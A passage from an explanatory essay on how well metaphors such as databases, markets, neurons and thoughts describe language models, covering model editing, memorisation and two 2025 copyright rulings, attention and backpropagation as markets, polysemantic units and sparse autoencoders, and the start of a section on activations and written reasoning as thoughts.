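The experiments support the first part of this claim better than the second. They show that the edits were shallow, but an edit is an artificial change to one matrix, and a model that learned a fact from thousands of sentences may have stored it in both directions. Whether a model knows a fact also depends on how we define knowledge, since we say people know the alphabet even though most can recite it much more easily forwards than backwards.

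Later work has made the original editing results look less impressive. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models on negated questions. If an edit makes English someone's native language, the model should not answer "English" when asked which language is not their native one. The paper concludes that most of editing's apparent success comes from shortcuts that push the model towards the new word regardless of what the question means. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by testing edited models on ordinary question answering, and attributes the better results in earlier work to idealised test conditions. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), getting edited facts to carry over to new tasks "remains far from satisfactory", although the paper raises the possibility that the usual way of testing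 this is partly responsible.

The database metaphor therefore leads people to expect one correct thing about editing and several wrong ones. Researchers can change a model's answer about one subject while leaving most others alone. But finding where a fact seems to be stored doesn't show where an edit will work, and changing the fact often doesn't change the model's answers about its consequences.

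### When a chatbot does look something up

Many chatbots can now search the web, which involves a real lookup. The model or the software around it writes a search query, a search engine finds matching pages in its index, and the software adds text from those pages to the prompt. The transformer then computes the next token as usual, but the answer may now be in the prompt, where attention can copy it. Companies can connect a chatbot to their own records in the same way. A shop's assistant that reports when a parcel will arrive has to get the date from a database, because training could not have put it in the weights.

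*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for explaining AI to the public, includes a teaching card titled "ChatGPT is not a database". According to the card, the model itself has no lookup strategy, searches happen outside it, and its output doesn't necessarily match what the search finds. A chatbot can retrieve the right page and still misreport it, because it generates a sentence about the page in the same way as any other sentence.

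Some of the 45% who chose the database may have been thinking of a product with web search, and they were partly right about it. They were still wrong about "the exact answer", because a search usually returns documents and the model writes the answer. The poll can't show how many people reasoned this way, but its results on hallucination suggest that many did not. Only 51% knew that AI systems hallucinate, or make things up, and chatbot users were slightly less likely to know this than people who never use chatbots (49% against 52%).

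### Passages that models can repeat

A model can also reproduce some texts word for word without any search. Researchers call this memorisation. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to produce more than 600 passages that matched its training data exactly, including some people's contact details.

A model doesn't need a stored copy of a passage, in the usual sense, to reproduce it. Training raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the training data. If a passage appears many times, each of its tokens can become almost certain to follow the ones before it. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If each correct token has a probability of 90%, the model will produce the whole passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it will do so in more than one in three attempts.

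No model can memorise most of its training data this way. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Its 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, provide less than a hundredth of a bit per token, which is far too little to reconstruct the text. But the weights have ample room for some song lyrics, famous speeches and software licences, which are short and appear on many websites. The claim that a model stores its training data is therefore false in general, though it can be true of a particular text.

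### What two courts decided

This distinction has legal consequences because copyright law restricts copying. In November 2025, a German court and an English court each ruled on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had output large parts of them in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the lyrics had to be present in the weights and that this counted as copying, even though the weights express them only as probabilities. A compressed music file also consists of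 numbers that a program has to turn into sound.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so it is not direct evidence about language models. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The High Court in London still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. It ruled that the model was not, because its weights did not store any of Getty's photographs and never had.

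The two courts, which seem to contradict each other, had different evidence and applied different laws. In Munich, GEMA could show lyrics that the model had produced. In London, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. It did not claim that the weights contained them. The Munich court asked whether nine particular texts could be recovered from the weights, which experiments can test. A court that asks instead whether a model is a database of its training data will tend to look for one answer that covers every work.

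The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy.

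## Do the parts of a transformer trade like a market?

The database metaphor treats a model's contents as records that stay inactive until a program fetches them. In market metaphors, parts of the model are more active: they look for things, offer things and compete. People apply these metaphors to the tokens in a text, to the weights during training, and to the whole model as a way of pooling what many people have written. These are separate claims, since tokens can compete for weight in a softmax whether or not training works like trade, and a model can pool people's knowledge even if none of its parts act like buyers.

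### Tokens that seek and offer

In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describe attention as "a matchmaking service for words". They picture queries and keys as checklists. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query from "his" might specify a noun describing a male person. The key from "John" matches, so the network copies information about John into the vector for "his".

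Lee and Trott point out that the network performs these steps, not the words. They attribute the steps to the words to stress that a transformer works on single words instead of whole sentences. The picture also conveys how much matching goes on. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it runs 9,216 attention operations for every new word.

But attention differs from a dating agency, whose matches are mutual and usually exclusive. In a decoder, attention passes information from "John" to "his" but not back, and "John" can match any number of later words.

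Softmax adds something that looks more like a market, because each token's weights must sum to one. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* gives an example in which the token "it" spreads its attention over five words, with most of the weight on "cat". Suppose a sixth word joins them and its key scores exactly as high as the one from "cat":

| | "cat" | Second word | Third | Fourth | Fifth | New word |
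|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | – |
| After (rounded) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The newcomer takes 37% of every other word's weight, much as a successful new product takes market share. Economists even use the same formula, which they call the logit model, to predict market shares. It has a well-known weakness there. A new cola should take customers mainly from other colas, but the formula makes it take the same proportion from milk. In attention, that is how the operation really works, as long as the other scores stay the same. Someone who reasons from actual shops would wrongly expect a new animal in the sentence to take its weight mainly from "cat". (In a real prompt the other scores can change too, because an added word affects the vectors of the words after it.)

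A market can also shut a seller out. *Attribution Markets* (2026) compares ways of dividing credit between planned tasks and the actions people performed, including a Fisher market, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. About 85% of the shares the Fisher market produced were exactly zero, while softmax produced no zeros.

Attention differs from a market most in what is scarce. A shop that sells its last loaf has no bread left, but a token loses nothing when other tokens use its value, since the layer only copies the numbers. Ten later words can each give "John" nearly all of their weight, and the value isn't divided among them. No price rises to ration the demand. The only limited quantity is each query's single unit of weight, and unlike a shopper's budget, it must all be used even when nothing matches. Using a fact several times in one answer doesn't use up the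 model's attention for it, though a user who took the market metaphor literally might worry that it does.

### Prices and derivatives

The comparison between markets and training has more mathematics behind it. Training requires calculating how much each number inside the network affects the final error. Backpropagation does this by starting at the output and working backwards one step at a time. John Wentworth argues in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (2018) that prices in a competitive supply chain follow the same calculation.

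Suppose one firm turns each unit of x into three units of y, and another turns each unit of y into two units of z:

$$y = 3x, \qquad z = 2y$$

If z sells for 1, an extra unit of y brings the second firm 2. At any lower price it would want to buy more, and at any higher price it would stop buying, so competition pushes the price of y to 2. An extra unit of x becomes three units of y, so x is worth 6. Backpropagation asks how much z changes when y or x changes slightly, and gets the same numbers:

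$$\frac{dz}{dy} = 2, \qquad \frac{dz}{dx} = 2 \times 3 = 6$$

Wentworth's example is a chain of companies that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into plastic and plastic into food containers. His production functions are curved, so the value of an extra unit of ethylene depends on how much the firms already use. Derivatives in a neural network likewise depend on the input.

This metaphor correctly predicts that each part needs very little information. The firm that makes y has to know the price of y, but not what anyone does with z. Suppose the 3 in y = 3x is a weight that training can adjust, and x is 5. Raising the weight by 0.01 raises y by 0.05, and since each unit of y is worth 2, z rises by 0.1. This calculation requires only the value passed back from the next step (2) and the input that the weight multiplies (5). In a real network, the end product is an error, and training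 adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Wentworth says he is assuming that no firm is big enough to influence prices and that the market has already reached equilibrium. Even then, cause and effect may run in a different direction in a market than in backpropagation, where values at the end of the chain determine the values before them. This holds directly in a market only if the price of the final product is fixed. Otherwise, a shortage of gas could make the containers more expensive. Away from equilibrium, he writes, a market behaves like an unusual variant of gradient descent, a general method of improving something by small steps. One commenter was usually suspicious of claims that one system is "basically just" another, and so thought it valuable to write out the model behind such a claim for people to check.

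A further limit, which matters more for transformers, concerns goods with several uses. A footnote to the post extends the result to such goods, but Wentworth later said he no longer knew how to handle that case. Suppose two later steps use y, and an extra unit is worth 2 to one and 5 to the other. A barrel of ethylene can go to only one buyer, so it goes to the one who will pay 5, and that is its price. In a network, both steps can use the same number, so backpropagation adds the two values and gets 7.

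All the later layers of a transformer can read what one layer adds to the residual stream. Economists call things that many people can use at once without using them up, such as a lighthouse's beam, non-rival. Competitive markets are notoriously bad at pricing them. So the derivatives used in training still measure what an extra unit of something is worth, but they often differ from the price a market would set.

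These price-like numbers also belong to training. A finished model answers a question by computing activations from the first layer to the last, without computing any derivatives. Researchers can calculate derivatives to study a finished model, but the model doesn't use them to answer questions. Its weights stay the same however many questions people ask, whereas a market keeps adjusting its prices while it runs.

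### Bidders without budgets

Some researchers describe parts of the model as traders. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models a language model's answer as the result of an "auction of ideas", in which components such as attention heads bid for influence. Each bidder's utility is how much it values the answer minus what it pays. Karpowicz uses theorems about auctions to prove that under certain conditions, such as when all the components contest the same fact, no way of combining their reports can have four desirable properties at once, including truthful reports and the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

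Karpowicz also applies the idea to a simplified transformer, where the combined answer is assigned more confidence than its parts contributed. He notes that drawing the boundaries between the parts differently changes this gap but not the model's output. Real bidders are harder to redraw, because listing one person twice in an auction's records doesn't create a second person with money. He also says the real players are the people who choose the architecture and train the model.

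Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, call attention "internally multiagent" and say that heads compete and coordinate. In their game, each head's loss is a fixed share of the model's prediction error, plus a penalty for large weights. If two heads have shares of 0.2 and 0.1, a change that cuts the error by 10 lowers the first head's loss by 2 and the second's by 1. Neither head can gain by making the model's predictions worse. Their first theorem shows that a head reducing its own loss moves in the same direction as it would if all the heads were pursuing one shared goal. They can therefore describe a point where training settles as a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its move alone.

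Chakrabarti and Balachundar also argue that heads impose "unpriced externalities" on one another when they duplicate information or make the same mistakes. Pollution is an externality because the factory doesn't pay for the harm. In a transformer, however, the loss used to train each head already counts any harm to the model's predictions on its training text. Ordinary training has no separate penalty for duplication, so they add one. This raised a small model's scores on hallucination tests by about 8% on average and left its average score on knowledge tests almost unchanged. Thinking of heads as players in a game may well have led them to a useful method, but the penalty works the same way without that metaphor.

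Words like "bid", "free-ride" and "coalition" suggest things that these equations don't contain, such as desires, budgets, lies and collusion. They could easily lead a reader to picture a committee of small agents, some of which might one day outwit the others. An attention head multiplies vectors by matrices that training has fixed. It has no budget, and it receives nothing when its output changes the answer. Heads also don't compete for a shared total, as tokens do. The layer adds their outputs, so a large contribution from one head doesn't directly reduce another's, although most models rescale the sum afterwards.

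Lee and Trott describe a case where the heads' roles are known. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Four others stopped them from copying "John", using information from two more heads that had detected the repeated name. The nine heads look more like an assembly line, in which each stage uses what earlier stages produced, than a market in which "Mary" outbid "John".

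A trained model could still contain agent-like processes, but researchers would need experimental evidence for them, since anyone can write an equation that gives a component a "utility".

### Assets that exist only in the accounts

In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) use economic language to keep track of which parts of a picture led an image-recognition transformer to its answer. The model cuts the picture into patches, with one vector each, and adds an extra token that collects information for the final decision. Cui and Fan describe the patches as a clan that meets once per attention layer to redistribute its assets. In their description, the extra token joins the clan with no assets and ends up with all of them.

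Cui and Fan define a patch's assets as its estimated contribution to the output, which they calculate from derivatives. They score each patch by adding up its assets at the start and after each meeting. Suppose patch A has 6 at the start and 1 after the first meeting, patch B has 4 both times, and all the assets go to the extra token at the second meeting. A then scores 7 and B scores 8, although B started with less.

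Cui and Fan call this a zero-sum game. The assets are shares of one fixed output, so if one patch gets more credit, others must get less. This is consistent with a token losing nothing when it passes on its value, because the vectors it passes on are copies. Cui and Fan include example images only as demonstrations, and they judge the method by the error in the underlying estimates. They don't test whether the story about the clan helps anyone understand the model.

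### Systems that really hold auctions

Some learning systems do contain bidders. In 1985, John Holland described the "bucket brigade", in which simple agents bid for the right to act and each winner pays the previous one. Eric Baum's Hayek system of 1996, named after the economist, removed agents that ran out of money.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues built a modern version in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each agent can make one kind of change to a situation, such as taking a particular action in a game. At every step, the agents bid for the current situation. The winner makes its change and sells the result to the winner of the next auction. If an agent pays 5, collects a reward of 1 from the game and sells the new situation for 6, it makes a profit of 2, so it could have bid up to 7 without losing money.

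The winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives agents a reason to bid what the situation is worth to them. Chang and colleagues also gave each agent a clone with the same valuation, so that the top two bids match and no money disappears between one step and the next. They proved that the best behaviour for the whole system is an equilibrium of agents that each pursue their own profit, though this doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn it.

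In this system, "bid", "price" and "profit" name quantities that the program calculates and uses, and each agent learns from its own profit. Chang and colleagues contrast this with a network trained by backpropagation, whose weights all share a single optimisation problem. They compare methods that assign credit from one central objective to a command economy. By that comparison, ordinary transformer training is more like central planning than trade.

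Wentworth's result doesn't contradict this. A planner who knew every firm's production function could work out that x is worth 6 without any buying or selling. That value comes from the production functions, so finding it in a network doesn't show that the network contains a market.

### The whole model as a market

Talk of bidding heads suggests many agents inside a model, but researchers have also compared models to markets to argue that the models aren't agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should think of large models as something like markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which let people use what others know.

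The market metaphor draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices summarise more information than anyone could gather alone. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise can use less tin without knowing whether a mine has closed or a rival has doubled its orders. The price is useful even though it omits nearly all the detail. A model's weights likewise condense an enormous amount of writing and lose most of it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants whose letters helped to train it.

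Unlike the picture of a lone thinking machine, this comparison makes clear that the knowledge came from people, and it leads to questions about who profits. Farrell and colleagues expect conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, as in the Munich lawsuit over song lyrics. They also expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. This is a tendency, not a limit on what models can do, just as markets aren't limited to goods that someone has sold before.

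The comparison fails because markets and models get different feedback. Prices respond within minutes when people change what they buy. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi acknowledge in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the largest language models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. Someone who posts a false claim online usually loses nothing, and others can copy it for free. One of the main reasons for trusting a market price therefore does not apply to a high probability from a model.

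Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this, though they accept that other kinds of AI system might one day be agents. On his website, Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". By retrieval he means passing on culture, as writing and printing do, rather than finding a record in a table.

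The analogy can't establish that much. Bureaucracies are also on the list of social technologies, and a government department can pursue a policy for decades. The comparison also fits training on human text better than the training that often follows. Developers now train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where the reward depends on whether the program works rather than on what people have written. Comparing a model's origins to a market doesn't show whether the model counts as an agent, because that depends on what it does.

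The word "market" also won't necessarily stop people from imagining an agent. Farrell and colleagues observe that people easily treat markets and states as agents, and newspapers often report that the markets are nervous or want lower interest rates. Someone used to such headlines could accept that a chatbot is like a market and still assume that it wants things.

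## Are the units of a network like neurons in a brain?

The artificial neuron began as a theory of real neurons. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated a nerve cell as a switch. The cell fires, meaning that it sends a signal of its own, if the number of signals reaching it at one moment meets a threshold. A single inhibiting signal stops it from firing. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs do, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these cells could carry out complicated logic, and they offered this as a partial account of how brains think.

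Engineers adapted the arithmetic to suit their machines. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which learned from its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In the 1980s, researchers replaced the on-off switch, which is hard to train by small adjustments, with a smooth curve. A unit in the 2017 transformer takes a weighted sum of 512 numbers, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero.

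Many newer models use a gated unit, which computes two weighted sums. It passes one, the gate, through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is −3, the unit's activation is about −5.3. A nerve cell can't fire a negative number of times, so this design has moved well away from biology.

### What the formula leaves out

Units resemble neurons in some ways. Like a unit, a nerve cell combines many inputs, some of which count for more than others, and its response isn't simply proportional to their total. Learning in the brain depends at least partly on changes in the strength of connections, much as training changes a network's weights.

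The formula leaves out nearly everything else about the cell. Nerve cells send brief pulses, and the timing of a pulse can matter, whereas a unit produces one number each time the model processes a token. Most nerve cells either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them, but a unit can raise some numbers in the residual stream and lower others. A cell also does more computing than a unit. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed networks with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex.

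Comparisons of size are often wrong too. Weights correspond to connections, which far outnumber cells in the brain, so a model with 86 billion weights does not have as many "neurons" as a human brain.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, came to resemble the brain in one way that nobody designed. It learned from labelled photographs, and according to *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, many of the 96 filters in its first layer respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, as many cells do in the first visual area of the cortex. Perhaps detecting such stripes is useful to any system that learns from photographs. But two systems that respond to similar things don't necessarily work the same way. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes several image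 models that predicted brain activity about equally well, but differed when researchers used them to design pictures that would control the firing of cells in monkeys.

### One unit, one concept

Physiologists often study a cell by showing an animal many pictures and noting which ones make the cell fire. AI researchers adopted the same method, running thousands of images or texts through a network and collecting those that activated a unit most strongly. Along with the method, they picked up the expectation that each unit would stand for something.

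Neuroscientists half-jokingly call the extreme version of this idea the grandmother cell, which would fire only at the sight of one's grandmother. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell close to this in an epilepsy patient. It responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to those of other people.

Early work on networks seemed to confirm the expectation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list half a dozen studies from 2012 to 2021 that found units closely matched to recognisable concepts, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to cat faces. In another, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable.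 *What One Neuron Knows* describes a method called network dissection, which finds the units an image network uses to recognise a scene. For a ski resort, these included units for snow and mountains. Setting them to zero stopped the network from recognising ski resorts, and changing their values in other ways could make it label the picture a bedroom.

The word "neuron" fits this expectation well, but there is also a mathematical reason to look at single units. Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change what the model does, but rotating units can, because the layer replaces negative numbers with zero in each unit separately. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1, which become 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair by a quarter turn first, the sums are 1 and 1, and the layer leaves both unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. So a researcher who had only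 heard the term "hidden unit" would still have had a reason to study units one at a time.

### Cats and cars

Researchers soon found exceptions called polysemantic units, which seem to have several unrelated meanings. In Inception v1, an image network from 2014, one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes Claude, used this example to argue that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

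If many units are polysemantic, labelling each one with a single concept gives false predictions. Someone who wanted a network to ignore cars might switch off a "car unit" and find that the network had become worse at recognising cats.

Deciding that a unit has two meanings also requires a way to count meanings. The blog post *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* points out that almost any sentence expresses an idea that some language could in theory put into one word. A unit that responds to both maternal and paternal uncles has one meaning in English but two in languages with a separate word for each.

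### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units.

Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to record whether a text mentions chess, whales or DNA. It can give each topic a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- chess is (1, 0)
- whales is (−0.5, 0.87)
- DNA is (−0.5, −0.87)

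If a text mentions several topics, the model adds their vectors. To check for a topic, it takes the dot product of the sum with that topic's direction and treats a negative result as zero.

| Topics in the text | Stored vector | Chess reading | Whales reading | DNA reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess and whales | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

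The readings are perfect when a text has one topic, too weak when it has two, and useless when it has all three. This is a good trade-off if the topics are rare. If each appears independently in one text out of 100, two or more appear together in only about one text in 3,400. A model that used one number for chess and one for whales, leaving none for DNA, would miss DNA in one text out of 100. If each topic appeared in half of all texts, the overlapping version would be wrong for half of them.

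If each of the two numbers is treated as a unit, the first is positive for chess and negative for whales and DNA. The second is positive for whales, negative for DNA and zero for chess. Neither unit has a topic of its own, although the model represents all three topics in an orderly way. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn arrangements like this one when features are rare.

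Units can be polysemantic even without superposition. A model with two units could store two topics in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units would then respond to both topics, even though each topic could have had its own unit.

### Looking for directions instead

If features are directions, a researcher has to find the directions first. The most popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first:

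$$h = \max(0,\; W_e\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,h$$

Here x is the vector of activations, and h is a much longer list of numbers. Training adjusts the two matrices, W_e and W_d, so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while most of the numbers in h are zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn (1, 0) into a list with one entry for each topic, (1, 0, 0). Anthropic applied an autoencoder to a layer of 512 units in a small language model and found thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

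Later results were less encouraging. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions had lost information that GPT-4 uses to predict text. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and they decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

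Features can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported activity in the fish's brain related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many places that some matched by chance. The paper describes similar false findings in AI research, where sparse autoencoders and several other tools can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

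This doesn't make every feature spurious, since amplifying a feature can change a model's output in line with its label. But a sensible-looking label is weak evidence unless researchers also try the method on a network that has nothing to find. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* suggests that even if a model is built entirely from separate features, many of them might not match any human concept.

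### Were the units readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field was wrong to abandon units. He co-wrote a 2020 article on Inception v1 that helped make the tangled examples famous, and he now thinks he misread them.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that the unit also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round things push its activation the other way. The foxes and fireboats are stronger evidence than the cats and cars, because one can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. Cammarata blames the old error partly on tools that generated an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The training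 photographs contained so many cats and dogs that fur and whiskers appeared in these images whatever the unit detected.

To test what happens when units are scarce, he also cut one layer of the network from 480 units to 10 and trained it again from the start, according to Leiphone. Each of the ten units came to cover a broader category, such as curves in general where there had been separate units for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of units by packing unrelated things together.

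A "pole" is one sign of a unit's activation, so a gated unit has a positive pole and a negative one. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of the units in a language model.

Cammarata says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He describes a unit that at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The history makes the unit's behaviour understandable, but someone who saw only the finished unit could reasonably call it polysemantic. He claims that units are readable, which is weaker than the old hope that each would stand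 for a single concept.

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, published more systematic tests in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers each have many small feed-forward blocks and send each token to only a few of them. An AI agent wrote a short description of each unit, and a second model used the description to predict the unit's behaviour. The second model could tell text that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American politics" would rule out most random text. A harder test used the description to guess the unit's strong activations token by token. When these guesses replaced a switched-off unit, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

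Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by looking at what a unit adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" a more likely answer to two questions on different topics, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so with a negative activation, which has no equivalent in a nerve cell. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

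In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose units for detecting harmful text. The chosen units were generally better at this than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers were more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no reason to revise the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

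These positions are closer than they sound, because understanding most units one at a time is different from understanding a model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 models needs per token. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92% of activations in their model's chosen experts raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. With the same limit on the error, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its units than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but it has so many more units that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every unit had a clear label, nobody could work out why the model chose a word by reading 286,000 labels.

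The article *Curve Detectors* had already stated that taking a network apart completely requires both the units and the circuits connecting them to be meaningful. The new work is good evidence that the units are meaningful, at least in models whose weights are public. The dispute is about how to study networks, and whichever side is right, being readable doesn't make a unit more like a brain cell.

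### Growth, feeling and damage

Brain comparisons reached the public early. When Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron in 1958, the *New York Times* called it the "embryo" of a computer that the US Navy expected to "be conscious of its existence". Brain imagery is still common. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Melanie Mitchell about why AI doesn't think like a human, has an illustration of scientists examining a mechanical brain.

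Popular explanations often describe language models as growing, like brains. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls them "grown, not built" and describes a neural network as a set of simulated neurons. The growth metaphor correctly suggests that nobody chooses the weights one by one or knows in advance everything a model will be able to do. But engineers normally fix the number of units before training starts, and a finished model doesn't keep developing as people use it unless its developer trains it further.

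Nerves carry pain, so a reader may suppose that something made of neurons can feel. But a unit in a network shares only a name with the cells that make a burn hurt, and its activation is a number that multiplies a fixed vector. The name is therefore not evidence for or against a model feeling anything, since that question depends on what produces feeling.

Units are most like neurons in how damage to them affects the whole system. People can lose some brain cells without noticing, and a model can lose many of its weaker activations with little effect. Damage in one place can also impair a specific ability. For example, reversing a single unit in Qwen2.5-7B made the model much worse at recalling facts about Barack Obama. But a model doesn't heal by itself, and an engineer can undo the damage completely by loading the original weights.

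Lay readers could easily draw these inferences from the words, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do. A 2026 commentary in The Conversation argues that pictures of artificial brains distort what people think AI can do, but it reports no experiment comparing people who saw such a picture with people who didn't.

The closest evidence comes from studies of how people judge writing about human psychology. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that readers found an article's reasoning more convincing when a brain scan accompanied it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Michael and colleagues repeated the test in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found little or no effect. Written references to the brain may matter more than pictures of it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant sentences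 about the brain to bad explanations of human behaviour. Lay readers and students found the explanations more satisfying with these sentences, but experts in neuroscience did not.

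## Are activations and written reasoning thoughts?

"Thoughts" can mean two things in writing about language models. Some researchers use the word for activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Companies use it for the text that many chatbots write before answering, often under a heading such as "Thinking". Anyone can read this written reasoning, but interpreting activations takes special tools.

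"Intermediate computation" would be an accurate name for both activations and written reasoning. Calling them "thoughts" implies at least four more things. A thought has content, meaning it is about something, such as spiders or tomorrow's weather. It has a causal role, because what people think affects what they do. People also usually endorse their thoughts. Someone who thinks it will rain accepts that it will, while someone who merely imagines rain does not. Finally, thinking often feels like something to the thinker. Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others. A shopping list, for example, has content and affects what people buy, but it doesn't believe or feel anything.

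### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that describes activations in plain English. The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says of activations that "like neural activity in the human brain, they encode Claude's thoughts".

The tool uses three copies of the same model. One copy processes a text as usual, and researchers record one of its activation vectors. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives that vector and writes a description of it. The third copy, the reconstructor, uses only the description to produce an estimate of the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer and the reconstructor when the estimate is close to the original.

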